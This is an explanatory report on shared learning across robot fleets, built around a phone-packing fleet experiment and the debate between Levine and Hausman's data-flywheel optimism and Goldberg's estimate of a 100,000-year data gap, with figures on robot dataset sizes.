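# Shared learning across robot fleets and the pace of robotics progress

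## How robots learn from one another's experience

Fleet learning means using the experience of many robots to improve one shared control model, then sending the improved model back to all of them. This works because a robot's skill is a file of numbers that any robot of the same build can copy and run, whereas a worker who has learned to pack boxes cannot transfer the whole skill to a colleague. By 2017, researchers were training one model on several robot arms at once. Much of the current interest comes from a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that already existed, but Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that no comparable public stock of robot data exists.

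### The basic terms, on one task

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by a team from Tsinghua University and the companies AGIBOT and Infinigence AI, describes a two-armed robot that packs a new phone into its box. The paper breaks this job into ten steps, including laying a charging cable in its compartment, passing the charging adapter from one gripper to the other in mid-air, pushing the phone into the box and pressing the lid shut. The whole job takes two to three minutes, and an early fumble can spoil later steps.

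The robot's policy, written π(A | o, g), is the trained model that controls it. The policy takes an observation o from the robot's sensors and an instruction g, and produces a sequence of actions A. For the phone packer, o is three camera images and 16 numbers for the positions of the joints and grippers, g is the sentence "Pack the phone", and A is the next 30 positions for the arms and grippers, about one second of movement. The policy then repeats this process with new images.

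The policy here is a vision-language-action model. Developers build such a model by taking one pretrained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot movements, so that general knowledge, such as what a charger looks like, carries over (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes from its definition any system in which the large model only chooses among ready-made skills. The phone packer started from π0, a model by the company Physical Intelligence that had already been trained on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings.

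It still had to learn this particular job, and people showed it how. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through the task while the system records the camera images and joint positions. Imitation learning then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. The model predicts the next movement from the images, and the training software adjusts the model to shrink the difference between its prediction and what the operator did. Potter notes that collecting demonstrations ties up both a robot and a person, that operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up useful. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) observes that a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. Its errors also compound, because when the gripper drifts a little, the camera shows a scene that no demonstration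 contained, and the next movement is worse.

Interventions address that drift. A person watches the robot work, takes over when the adapter is about to slip, corrects the problem and returns control to the robot. The recording then includes a recovery from a situation the policy actually gets into. The phone-packing team trained only on segments in which the human controlled every movement. It also discarded the first moments after each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls.

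Reinforcement learning trains the policy from the outcomes of its own attempts. It often uses a second model, the value function, to estimate how well an attempt is going. If the estimated chance of success is 0.7 as the left gripper lifts the adapter and 0.4 after a clumsy handover, the handover has an "advantage" of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, and training makes the policy less likely to produce similar movements. Amin and colleagues, at Physical Intelligence, label each recorded action according to its advantage, train the policy on good and bad actions alike, and then run the robot with the label set to "good".

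None of this works from scratch, because a policy that never succeeds offers nothing to reinforce. In a 2017 experiment described in the newsletter Understanding AI, 25 human demonstrations cut the time needed to train a simulated robot to hammer a nail from 50 hours to about six. The phone-packing team therefore trained its policy first on demonstrations, then on interventions, and finally on the robots' own attempts. The team used no value function in the last stage. The policy imitates the fleet's successful attempts, and the failures determine which parts of those successes it practises most.

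### The fleet loop

Each robot in the fleet runs a recent version of the shared policy at its own table. An episode is one attempt, which ends in a closed box or a failure. For a typical phone-packing episode, the system records images, joint positions and movements over about 3,500 time steps, which take up 1.58 gigabytes. People no longer steer the robots, which saves the most labor, but a person still has to mark each episode as a success or a failure and reset the table.

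The labelled episodes then go into a common store. When one robot drops the adapter, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure, searches the whole fleet's successful episodes for similar moments, and picks the closest matches, typically ten. Training then uses those moments more often, so one robot's success can help correct another's failure.

A policy that trains only on the newest experience during an update may lose older skills, so *SOP* (2026), an earlier fleet system from AGIBOT, mixes new episodes with the original demonstrations. It keeps the share of each between 20 and 80 per cent and gives every task equal weight.

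Finally, the robots download the new version. In *SOP*, they typically do this within seconds or tens of seconds and switch to it between episodes, because changing the policy mid-episode would corrupt the recording. A commercial operator would presumably test each version before release, since an update can make a policy worse. The research fleets test after release. The phone-packing team, for example, sent out new versions throughout the training run and held its formal trials at the end, on two robots that had contributed no training data.

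### Copying, parallel collection and feedback

People often describe copying a skill from one robot to another as robots learning from each other. Once a policy packs phones well, installing it on the thousandth robot takes almost no extra work if that robot has the same build, though even robots of the same model differ somewhat in hardware and calibration. Copying greatly increases the work a fleet can do with a finished skill, but it doesn't by itself help the robots learn the next one.

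Collecting data on many robots at once saves calendar time. The usual unit is the robot-hour, one hour of recorded operation by one robot. In a single working day, 96 phone-packing robots logged about 660 robot-hours and 9,834 episodes. One robot working the same hours each day would have needed about three months. But the time saved may not be proportional to the number of robots. AGIBOT's own paper, *SOP* (2026), reports that the policy reached 80 per cent success after 174 minutes with one robot, 127 minutes with two and 72 minutes with four. AGIBOT describes the speedup as near-linear, but four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one and used 287 robot-minutes in total, compared with 174 for one robot.

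More robots can also bring more variety. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning while Deploying* that any single robot meets only a small part of what a fleet will face. Variety matters because only some of the recorded robot-hours, the effective hours, teach the policy something new. For example, the policy learns little from one more phone after thousands of nearly identical ones.

A fleet of fixed size still gives only a one-time increase in speed. If N robots each record h hours a day, the policy has N × h × t hours of data behind it after t days. The data grows at a constant rate, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If errors fall by the same fraction with each doubling, a pattern that a scaling law (a fitted formula linking error to data, model size or computing power) can describe, progress slows even though the robots keep recording at the same rate.

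Feedback between deployment and learning could have a lasting effect on the pace of progress. If a better policy makes robots worth deploying in more places, the fleet grows and collects more data, which improves the policy further. This loop is called the data flywheel. A fleet that doubled every year would soon double its accumulated data about every year too. Under the same scaling pattern, the policy would then keep improving at a steady pace instead of slowing down, for as long as the fleet could keep growing at that rate.

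Researchers also use the word "flywheel" in a narrower sense. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) defines it as repeated rounds of deployment, data collection, curation and model improvement, which a single robot can carry out. Wang and colleagues apply the term to a fleet of 16 robots that share one policy across eight tasks. Such experiments can show that experience improves a policy, but a laboratory with a fixed number of robots cannot test whether the improvement wins enough new customers to enlarge the fleet.

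### Sharing recordings or sharing updates

The loop as described depends on sending recordings away from where the robot works. The phone packers produced roughly 15 terabytes in a day, at 1.58 gigabytes an episode, but could send it easily because they stood at one site with a dedicated 30-gigabit link to the cloud. Recordings from a home or a rival's factory are harder to share. *FedVLA* (2025) warns that a robot's images, instructions and movements can contain sensitive information about the people around it, and *RoboFL* (2026) adds that they can reveal a company's proprietary procedures.

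Federated learning leaves the recordings where they are. Each robot or site trains its own copy of the model and periodically sends the changed parameters, or the gradients (the directions in which training would change them), to an aggregator, which combines them into a new shared model. *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026) lists privacy, bandwidth and organisational boundaries among the reasons for choosing this method. In the simplest scheme, the aggregator takes a weighted average, θ = Σ (nₖ / n) θₖ, where nₖ is the number of episodes site k trained on, n is the total across all sites, and θₖ is the site's resulting parameters.

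Averaging works less well when the sites do different things. If one packs phones and another folds shirts, their updates move the parameters in different directions, and the average may suit neither task. *ForgeVLA* (2026) describes this drift as especially severe in robotics, where tasks, robot bodies and surroundings vary widely between sites. *FedDRMan* (Pal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calls naive averaging destructive in such cases. It groups sites whose updates are compatible and keeps a separate model for each group, which gives up part of the advantage of one shared model. The privacy gain is also partial. *RoboFL* exchanges only a set of adaptation parameters, but according to its ethics statement, this provides no formal privacy guarantee and the updates may still leak information.

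Federated robot learning is also young. *FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025) introduced what it describes as the first benchmark for federated learning in manipulation, and the benchmark's 160,000 demonstrations come from simulated environments. AGIBOT's physical fleets instead pool their recordings centrally, which makes it easier than in federated learning to relabel old episodes or search every robot's successes for a match to one robot's failure. The pace of progress therefore depends on the number of robots supplying data to the same model, which may be far smaller than the number of robots in the world.

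### Breadth and reliability

Broad physical competence is the ability to do most ordinary manual tasks reliably in unfamiliar places without new task-specific training. For example, a robot with this ability could wash the dishes in a kitchen it had never encountered.

High reliability is hard to achieve even on one task. If each of the ten steps of phone packing succeeded 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole job would succeed only 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99 per cent a step, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time. The 96-robot fleet raised success on the whole job from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, which on the same assumption implies about 99.8 per cent a step. A phone factory would value that improvement, but the policy is specific to the task and to one model of robot, and the result gives no reason to expect that it could pack a different product, such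 as a toaster.

A model can also handle a wide range of tasks without being reliable at them. *SOP* starts from the premise that pretraining has made vision-language-action models general but not proficient enough for real work. High benchmark scores can also mislead. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

Reliability on one task requires a success rate close to 1 on a task the policy has practised. Broad physical competence requires a success rate close to 1 on most everyday tasks, including many the policy has never practised. It therefore depends on transfer, meaning success on objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately by letting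 a policy practise on one set of tasks and testing it on others. They find that practice can help with unpractised tasks if the training tasks are varied enough, but they add that the two sets must be related and that generalisation to arbitrary tasks is unrealistic.

People disagree about whether fleet learning will bring broad physical competence sooner, and by how much. Some expect growing fleets to create a feedback loop that brings rapid gains, with the best robots gathering the most data and improving fastest. Others expect fleets to gather data too slowly at first, because of what Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, described to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem": robots must be useful before anyone deploys them, and making them useful takes data. Still others expect simulation, video of people at work or general AI models to matter more than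 fleet data.

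## The case that growing fleets will bring rapid gains

The expectation that robots will improve quickly by sharing experience is older than the models that now control them. It grew out of cloud robotics, a term the roboticist James Kuffner coined in 2010 for robots that use computers and data elsewhere on the internet. The current version, which researchers at Physical Intelligence have set out at length, adds a commercial mechanism called the data flywheel.

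### From cloud robotics to a "Cambrian explosion"

A humanoid that recognises faces and plans its own steps needs a powerful computer and a large battery to run it. *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (Kuffner, 2010) proposed separating the motors and sensors from the high-level software and moving the heavy processing to a network of computers. Kuffner, a Carnegie Mellon professor then working at Google, told a conference that year that this would make robots "lighter, cheaper, and smarter", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots With Their Heads in the Clouds*. He later said in a speech that robots and self-driving cars should also be able to learn from one another and become more intelligent collectively, according to The Robot Report's *Cloud robotics will lead to general purpose robots, says Toyota's Kuffner* (2016).

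Gill Pratt, who had run the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for disaster-response robots, based an argument about the pace of progress on this idea. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) compared robotics with the period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified very quickly. One theory is that the evolution of vision caused that burst, and deep learning had just given robots much better vision.

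Pratt starts from the premise that the technologies inside a robot keep improving, several of them exponentially. A summary of his article, *Robotics someone who ran DARPA's Robotics Challenge looks ahead* (2015), lists eight drivers of this progress, including computing power, data storage, wireless communication, batteries and computer-controlled manufacturing.

He adds that cheap storage and computing change how a robot can decide what to do. Engineers used to write separate rules for perception, planning and control. A robot with enough memory could instead search a huge store of earlier experiences, find one that matches its current situation and act on it. The phone-packing fleet's software does something similar during training, when it looks up successes that resemble a failure.

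Robots can also share those experiences far faster than people can. In *A Robot Cambrian Explosion*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes Pratt's estimate that people communicate at about 10 bits per second and robots at over a gigabit per second, roughly 100 million times as fast. A person needs decades of learning before adding much to common knowledge, but a new robot can start with what all the others have learned and contribute almost at once.

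The last step in the argument is deep learning, which can turn millions of recorded examples into associations that apply to new cases. Every robot then learns from the experience of all robots, so they improve faster as their number rises. Pratt called this a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth". He gave no date and wrote that the timing was hard to tell.

The factor of 100 million matters less than it seems to. A phone-packing episode takes two to three minutes to record, while its 1.58 gigabytes take about 13 seconds to send over a one-gigabit link, and a faster link can shorten only the sending. A reader commenting under Kling's post also asked how a robot would know what had not worked unless a person told it. The phone-packing robots of 2026 still depended on a person to tell them.

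In a passage reproduced on the blog Afflictor, Pratt answered one objection, that robots might get better at well-defined tasks without becoming generally capable. Computers, for example, can beat the best human chess player, but no chess program can win at tic-tac-toe. Pratt replied that programmers build the rules of chess into a chess program, whereas deep learning uses general techniques with little structure specific to any one problem. This is a good reason to think that one method can learn many tasks, but it doesn't show whether learning one task helps with the next.

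Ashutosh Saxena, who started the RoboBrain project at Cornell in 2014, made bolder claims about how robots would share learning and how soon it would bring results. RoboBrain was a shared store of knowledge that a robot asked for sweet tea could use to look up what the words meant, where tea might be and how to pick up the container. "If one robot learns, then the knowledge is propagated to all the robots," he wrote in MIT Technology Review. The supporting evidence was modest. Saxena taught one robot to lift small cups and place them on a table, and a colleague at Brown University used the downloaded information to train a robot with a different body to do the same in another setting. In the magazine's *Robots That Teach Each Other* (2016), Saxena predicted "an explosion in the ability of robots" within five to ten years.

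The ten years in Saxena's forecast end in 2026. Robots have improved a great deal, but *SOP*, a paper from AGIBOT, still described general robot models as unready for real work this year. The forecast is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weaker evidence against shared learning itself, because RoboBrain shared a library of knowledge, while today's fleets share a whole policy.

Researchers have also tried pooling data on a larger scale. In 2023, Google and the University of California, Berkeley joined 32 other laboratories in a project called RT-X, which combined recordings from many kinds of robot so that a new robot could learn from all of them. The organisers started the project because the most impressive results usually worked only in one laboratory, on one robot, for a handful of behaviours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Global Project to Make a General Robotic Brain*.

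### Levine's case for an early flywheel

Sergey Levine has argued for shared learning for about a decade. In *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience*, Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan (2016) warned that a robot learning only from its own experience could take far too long to become useful, and suggested that robots pool their experience over a network. Levine later co-founded Physical Intelligence, and by 2025 he was placing his hopes in robots that customers were using.

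In September of that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him for dates in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine said he thinks less about when general-purpose robots will be finished than about when the flywheel will start. For that, a robot must do something people want done, and do it well enough for real use. He called single-digit years "very realistic" for this and hoped it would take one or two.

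Levine gave a loose estimate of about 2030 for a robot that can run a household on its own. He first said it would probably take a single-digit number of years, if the work went to plan with a bit of luck. Patel then narrowed the range, and Levine agreed that five years was "a good median". Patel inferred that such a robot could also do most blue-collar work, but Levine did not endorse this. He declined to say what share of physical work robots could do in five years. He expected them to start with a narrow range of jobs, often under human supervision, and gradually take on more.

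Gradually expanding the work robots do is central to Levine's case. The more narrowly a company defines a robot's job, the sooner it can put the robot to work. A robot might start by making coffee and eventually run the coffee shop. Levine compares this with coding assistants, which began by completing single functions and took on larger pieces of software as they improved.

He also thinks mistakes in many manual tasks are easier to recover from than mistakes in driving. Most people would let a child try washing the dishes without constant supervision, but nobody would let one learn to drive that way. When a robot misfolds a T-shirt, the error is visible, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice. The robot can then try again, which finishes the job and provides a useful training example. People working alongside a robot also have a reason to help it succeed.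 While developing π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, Levine's team found that once the model was good enough, people could improve it by telling the robot what to do next, such as putting a cup in the sink, without steering its arms.

The common sense that comes with pretraining should also help robots avoid some mistakes. Levine gives the example of a sign warning of a slippery floor. A current model can predict what might happen to someone who walks there, which no self-driving car could do in 2009.

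Patel worried that robots would still need thousands of episodes for each subtask of each job. Levine answered that a model trained on sufficiently varied behaviour starts to combine learned behaviours in new ways. One laundry-folding policy accidentally picked up two T-shirts and, when the second got in the way, threw it back in the bin. When researchers dropped other items on the table, it put those back as well. Nobody had planned to collect data for this. The example is suggestive but weak evidence that the policy invented the behaviour, since an operator may have put a stray shirt back during the recordings. Levine concedes that the training data may also explain a similar case, in which a robot set a fallen shopping bag upright.

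The falling cost of hardware should help the fleet grow. In 2014, Levine used a $400,000 research robot, a complete mobile machine with two arms. He later bought individual arms for his Berkeley laboratory at $30,000 each, and said Physical Intelligence was paying about $3,000 an arm, roughly a tenfold drop in the price of an arm. Levine thinks cheaper robots mean more robots and therefore more data.

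He was much less sure how much data the robots would need. By the company's last count, its robot data was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets developers use to train models on images and text together. He did not think hiring 100 times as many operators would solve the problem. More recordings of the usual kind would teach the robots more tasks, but making them fast, robust and able to handle rare cases sensibly might require different data, and the company did not yet know what kind.

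### What Physical Intelligence learned from deployment

In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital podcast from late 2025, Levine's colleagues Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg described reaching this limit. Their company was training robots to build chocolate boxes, make espresso and fold laundry. Performance levelled off as the team collected more demonstrations in the same way. It rose above that level when the team trained the policies on the robots' own attempts and on human corrections, the method that Amin and colleagues describe. Throughput, the amount of work a robot finishes in a given time, more than doubled on the three tasks. The team ran a coffee-serving robot for 13 hours in a row.

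Real work also exposed problems that the team would not have thought to simulate. A new shipment of flat cardboard had poor perforations, so the sheets stuck together and the robot ended up with two boxes on the table. It had to learn to separate them and put one back. Another time, the robot pressed coffee grounds down so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. Between 30 and 50 episodes of human correction made it gentler, a small number for a model pretrained on millions of episodes.

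Hausman expects deployment to become by far the largest source of robot data, eventually much larger than the internet. The π0 model behind the phone packer had trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings, and a thousand robots working ten hours a day would record that much in one day. He describes the cost of collecting this data as "basically negative" because customers pay for the work. But the cost is negative only if customers pay more than the robots, repairs and human supervision cost, and Hausman gave no figures for any of these.

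He did report that deployment had begun earlier than the company expected. The company had thought it would take about five years to put a robot to valuable work in a commercial setting, but it did so about two months before the interview. That meets Levine's condition that a robot do something people want done, but it is not yet a flywheel.

Hausman's interviewers asked whether learning to press coffee grounds made a robot better at folding boxes. Springenberg said it did not. He called the method a repeatable recipe that the team could apply to one problem after another, with all the corrections accumulating in the data. He did expect similar movements to carry over between tasks as the company scaled up. The value function already showed some sign of this, because it improved with data from other tasks. It could sometimes detect that the robot was holding a part of the coffee machine at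 the wrong angle 30 or 40 time steps before the attempt failed.

Without such transfer, each new job would need its own practice. Progress could still be fast if a few dozen corrections usually fixed a problem. But people would have to notice each problem and provide the corrections, so their time would limit how quickly robots could take on new jobs.

### AI workers that merge what they learn

A more dramatic version of the argument applies to software. Suppose that copies of one AI model worked in thousands of different jobs, that each copy learned on the job as a person does, and that the developer merged all their lessons into the next version. The model would be learning all those jobs at once and could soon know more than any human worker, even without further research breakthroughs. Patel asked Levine why this had not happened. Companies had already deployed language models widely,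 but no model was obviously "learning how to do every single job in the economy".

Levine answered that a slower flywheel already existed, because developers study how people use their models and adjust the models accordingly. He said this was hard to automate because it required extracting a reliable training signal from ordinary use. He saw no fundamental reason why robots would be different, but thought the problem was somewhat more manageable for them because physical mistakes are visible.

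Copying and merging carry over to robots fairly well if the robots are similar enough to share a policy, but learning on the job carries over only partly. Hausman described the π*0.6 method as more continual than earlier training because the model keeps improving after release, but said there was still room for robots to learn faster and acquire new skills this way.

A robot workforce is harder to expand than a software one. A developer can start another thousand copies of a software worker wherever there are spare processors, but somebody has to build, install and maintain another thousand robots.

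Physical practice is also slow because it cannot run faster than real time. A software agent may attempt a short programming task many times in an hour, but a robot making coffee has to wait as long as a person does for it to brew. Better policies recover some of the difference, since a robot that works twice as fast makes twice as many attempts in each robot-hour. Any further gain in speed has to come from robots practising in parallel. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would record 80,000 robot-hours daily, about as many hours as a person works in a forty-year career. But current policies generally need far more practice than a person does, and only some of those robot-hours would be effective hours.

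### The argument in numbered form

Pratt's argument and those of the Physical Intelligence researchers fit together as follows, with the section that examines each premise in brackets.

1. Developers can use the experience of many robots to train one shared policy. ("What experiments with shared learning have shown")
2. Pooled experience makes that policy better, including at tasks and in places the robots have not practised. ("Whether more experience brings new skills or only fewer errors")
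3. A better policy earns more deployment, because customers will put more robots to work in more places. ("The case that fleets will be slow to gather enough data" and "What self-driving cars show about learning from large fleets")
4. Deployment adds effective hours fast enough to outweigh the diminishing value of each further hour. ("How fast working fleets and their useful data can grow" and "How shared learning changes a forecast of robotics progress")
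5. Therefore, the policy keeps improving rapidly as the fleet grows, and robots reach broad physical competence sooner than they would without shared learning.

Even if all four premises hold, some other source of data could produce capable robots first (see "The case that simulation, human video and general AI models matter more"). Hausman accepts that simulation, human video and handheld recording devices may all help make robots ready for companies to deploy, but he expects deployment to provide far more data after that. Levine adds that experience of real tasks should make the other sources more useful, because a model trained to perform tasks can pick out the parts of a video that are relevant to them. He says that, similarly, a person watching a year of sports recordings would learn more about tennis if they knew beforehand that they were going to play it.

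The fourth premise also has a weaker and a stronger version. A fleet that keeps doubling could be enough for steady improvement, but Pratt's phrase "explosive growth" suggests that each improvement in the policy makes the fleet grow faster. Factories, supply chains and customers' budgets would have to keep up with that growth.

The third premise has the least direct evidence, since laboratory fleets cannot test it. Demand probably also rises unevenly with quality. Hausman thinks 95 per cent reliability would be enough for many jobs, such as folding laundry at home, but a job in which failure is dangerous or expensive needs much higher reliability. A policy that improves from 60 to 80 per cent on such a job might win no additional customers, and the fleet would then gain no new data from the improvement. Growth would depend on finding enough undemanding jobs to keep the robots in use while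 they learned the harder ones.

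## The case that fleets will be slow to gather enough data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees with Levine and Hausman that working robots can supply the data for general-purpose ones, but he expects this to take much longer than they do. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that robot surgeons and butlers would not arrive in the next two years, five years "or even 10 years". One of his main reasons is the number of hours robots would have to record.

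### The 100,000-year gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Goldberg's editorial in Science Robotics, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest comparable robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. The rest of the editorial proposes a way to close the gap, so he did not mean this as a forecast.

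Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, suggested measuring both robot data and text in hours. He counted the hours people had spent teleoperating robots and the hours a person would need to read the text. Goldberg went through the figures in *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast episode from the automation trade association A3. The reading would take about 1.2 billion hours, or 137,000 years without sleep (Goldberg says 120,000). Physical Intelligence's robot recordings total 10,000 hours, a little over a year.

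The text figure is plausible. An adult who reads 250 words a minute reads 15,000 words an hour, or 18 trillion words in 1.2 billion hours. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Treating an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot operation is harder to justify, because reading speed doesn't affect how much a model learns from a page. If people read twice as fast, the gap would halve, but robots would need as much data as before.

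Counting tokens avoids that problem but requires deciding how many tokens a robot's camera image is worth. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post in the newsletter It Can Think, sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used to train its language model Llama 2. It assumes that a robot yields one useful token per camera frame, at ten frames a second. One robot running without pause would need about 6,300 years to reach the target. The post raises this to 70,000 years because no robot produces useful data every second of the day. The result is close to Goldberg's, but partly by coincidence, since 2 trillion is only a ninth of 18 trillion. If each frame were worth 100 tokens, the estimate would fall from 70,000 years to 700.

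Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg thinks they will need more, because turning a stream of images into coordinated movements of many joints is harder than choosing the next word. But according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a person takes in only about 200 million tokens by adulthood and can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot within hours. This shows that far less data can be enough, though current training methods are far less efficient than people. Vision-language-action models also start with knowledge of objects and instructions from pretraining. Goldberg's figure is a rough guide to how much data current methods might need if robotics resembles language, and it could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more.

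### What the gap means for a fleet

One robot recording around the clock would need 100,000 years, or 876 million hours, to gather enough data. A robot that works 20 hours a day records 7,300 hours a year, so a fleet of 120,000 robots could record that much in one year, and 12,000 robots could do it in ten.

Growth changes the calculation even more. A fleet that starts with 1,000 robots and doubles every year would pass 120,000 robot-years in its seventh year. If the policy learned something new from only one hour in ten, the fleet would need 1.2 million robot-years, which it would reach in its eleventh year. For a fleet fixed at 12,000 robots, the same tenfold increase would turn ten years into a hundred. Under steady doubling, a large error in Goldberg's estimate therefore moves the date by only a few years, and the forecast depends much more on whether the fleet can keep doubling.

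Real fleets may record far less than 20 hours a day. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, in *PRIME-1*, reported in January 2025 that the company had deployed more than 80 of them and collected over 200,000 hours of data. A year later, Ambi Robotics (2026) reported over 250,000 hours in a press release. If those 80 machines stayed in service, the extra 50,000 hours come to less than two hours per machine a day. Both totals are rounded, so the true figure could be perhaps twice that, which is still far below 20.

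Lack of variety in the data is a more serious limit. Factories already have thousands of robots working around the clock, but Goldberg notes that most repeat one task, such as welding car bodies, and that their owners save little of the data. A robot that makes the same weld for a year could record thousands of hours of data, but perhaps only a few hours' worth would be useful. It Can Think finds the same lack of variety in most deployed robots' work and doubts that even laboratories offer enough.

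Hours from one kind of robot may also be of little use to another. Ambi's machines pick up parcels with suction cups, so their recordings contain a great deal about which surfaces will hold a seal but nothing about how fingers should grip scissors. When Ambi pretrained its model on public image datasets instead of pictures from its own robots, the error in judging distances rose by 23 per cent. This suggests that data from the job itself is valuable, but also that parcel data may not help much elsewhere.

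Companies may also be unable to use all the data they record. Satish and colleagues had trained on only about 10 per cent of Ambi's data, citing cost and computing power.

### How large the datasets have become

Goldberg's one-year figure is already out of date. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in a single year. The robotics company Generalist reported 270,000 hours in November 2025 (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*) and more than half a million in April 2026 (*GEN-1*). In July 2026, Xiaomi announced a model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours.

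The table gives these totals in years of continuous recording. Much of the growth has come from people recording their own work without a robot.

| Dataset | Hours | Years | Who or what made the recordings | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 0.04 | Teleoperated robots, some in homes | Satish and colleagues |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000 to 4,000, depending on the count | 0.2 to 0.5 | 22 kinds of robot, mostly in laboratories | Davison; Satish and colleagues |
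| ABC-130K, the largest open dataset | 3,500 | 0.4 | Robots performing tasks | Understanding AI |
| π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 | Teleoperated robots | Satish and colleagues |
| Scale AI | over 100,000 | 11 | Teleoperated and autonomous robots | Davison |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | 11 | People using handheld grippers | Xiaomi |
| Ambi Robotics | over 250,000 | 29 | Robots sorting customers' parcels | Ambi Robotics |
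| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices | Generalist |

The largest dataset is now 57 years long if recordings of people count, which narrows the gap from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold. The largest total from robots alone is Ambi's 29 years, all from parcel handling. In his editorial, Goldberg credited Ambi with 22 years of data but gave the largest dataset as one year, presumably because he was comparing only the varied, teleoperated recordings that developers use for general-purpose models. By that measure, the closest successor is Scale AI's 11 years of data.

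Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week in late 2025. At that rate, it would take about 1,700 years to record 876 million hours, or 100,000 years, of data. But its total nearly doubled in the five months between the two announcements, and if it doubled only once a year, it would still grow from 57 years of data to 100,000 in about 11 years.

The company announced that robotics was no longer limited by data, but when it compared eight pretraining datasets, it found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. A developer can therefore have plenty of hours of data and still lack the right kind.

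Money is another obstacle to gathering data on purpose. A guess in It Can Think puts the cost of running 1,000 robots for a year, with enough variety to be useful, at about $1 billion. At that price, 120,000 robot-years would cost $120 billion. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that he, like Hausman, expects robots' paid work to bring down the cost of data. Goldberg's plan also depends on this.

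### Starting with narrow jobs

Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots need varied data and that only general-purpose robots could gather it across ordinary work. He proposes starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same, such as parcel sorting or driving, which the robotaxi company Waymo does commercially. A company would master one such job, sell the robots and use their data to move into a related one.

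To get robots working well enough to sell, Goldberg would combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", in which engineers divide the job into modules. One module might locate a parcel in three dimensions, another choose where to grip it, and a third calculate joint angles that bring the arm there without hitting anything. The last is mostly geometry, which engineers can solve and check without training data. They can also test or replace one module without disturbing the others. Goldberg expects models that learn the whole job from data to overtake this approach eventually, but he thinks customers need reliable robots before then.

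Goldberg's main evidence is Ambi, which he co-founded. Over four years, its machines recorded 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about one package every seven seconds of operation. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person deals with it. The figures come from the company, and Goldberg has a financial interest in the approach he recommends. Still, customers paid for the work, which is commercial evidence that laboratory fleets cannot provide.

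The accumulated data has brought modest benefits so far. Pretraining on production images cut the error in judging distances by 19 per cent and the error in predicting whether a grip would hold by 16 per cent, compared with the company's previous best models. Satish and colleagues measured these errors on test images and did not report how many fewer parcels the robots dropped. Ambi has also moved into stacking parcels, which is quite different from sorting them. It says its stacking robot reached the market three times faster than its sorter because the company could reuse existing software skills.

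It is unclear how far a company can get by moving from job to job in this way. Stacking still involves parcels, suction cups and warehouses, and moving towards cooking or caring for an elderly person would change all three. In *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"* (2025), the abstract of a talk at MIT, Goldberg claims only that the data closes the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills". Ambi expects to pass 500,000 hours by the end of 2026, which would require it to record as much in under eleven months as in all its previous years. Even that would be 57 years of data, less than a thousandth of Goldberg's target.

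Because of the chicken-and-egg problem that Deepak Pathak describes, many companies are looking for a source of data that can grow before customers buy any robots. Some pay people to record themselves cleaning apartments or to steer robots in warehouses. The first company to find such a source could gain a large advantage, according to Understanding AI.

Ambi and Physical Intelligence have both found paying work for robots that are far from general, so the problem does not prevent deployment altogether. It remains a problem when a company wants varied data. A sorting robot can work profitably in a warehouse for years without collecting any data about kitchens, and a company can't collect data from many kitchens until it has a robot that is useful in them.

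### Whether engineering can replace some of the data

If engineers can build some physical knowledge into a robot, it has less to learn from experience. Six researchers debated how far this can go at the field's largest conference in May 2025, with Goldberg as moderator. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) recounts the arguments and was published alongside Goldberg's editorial.

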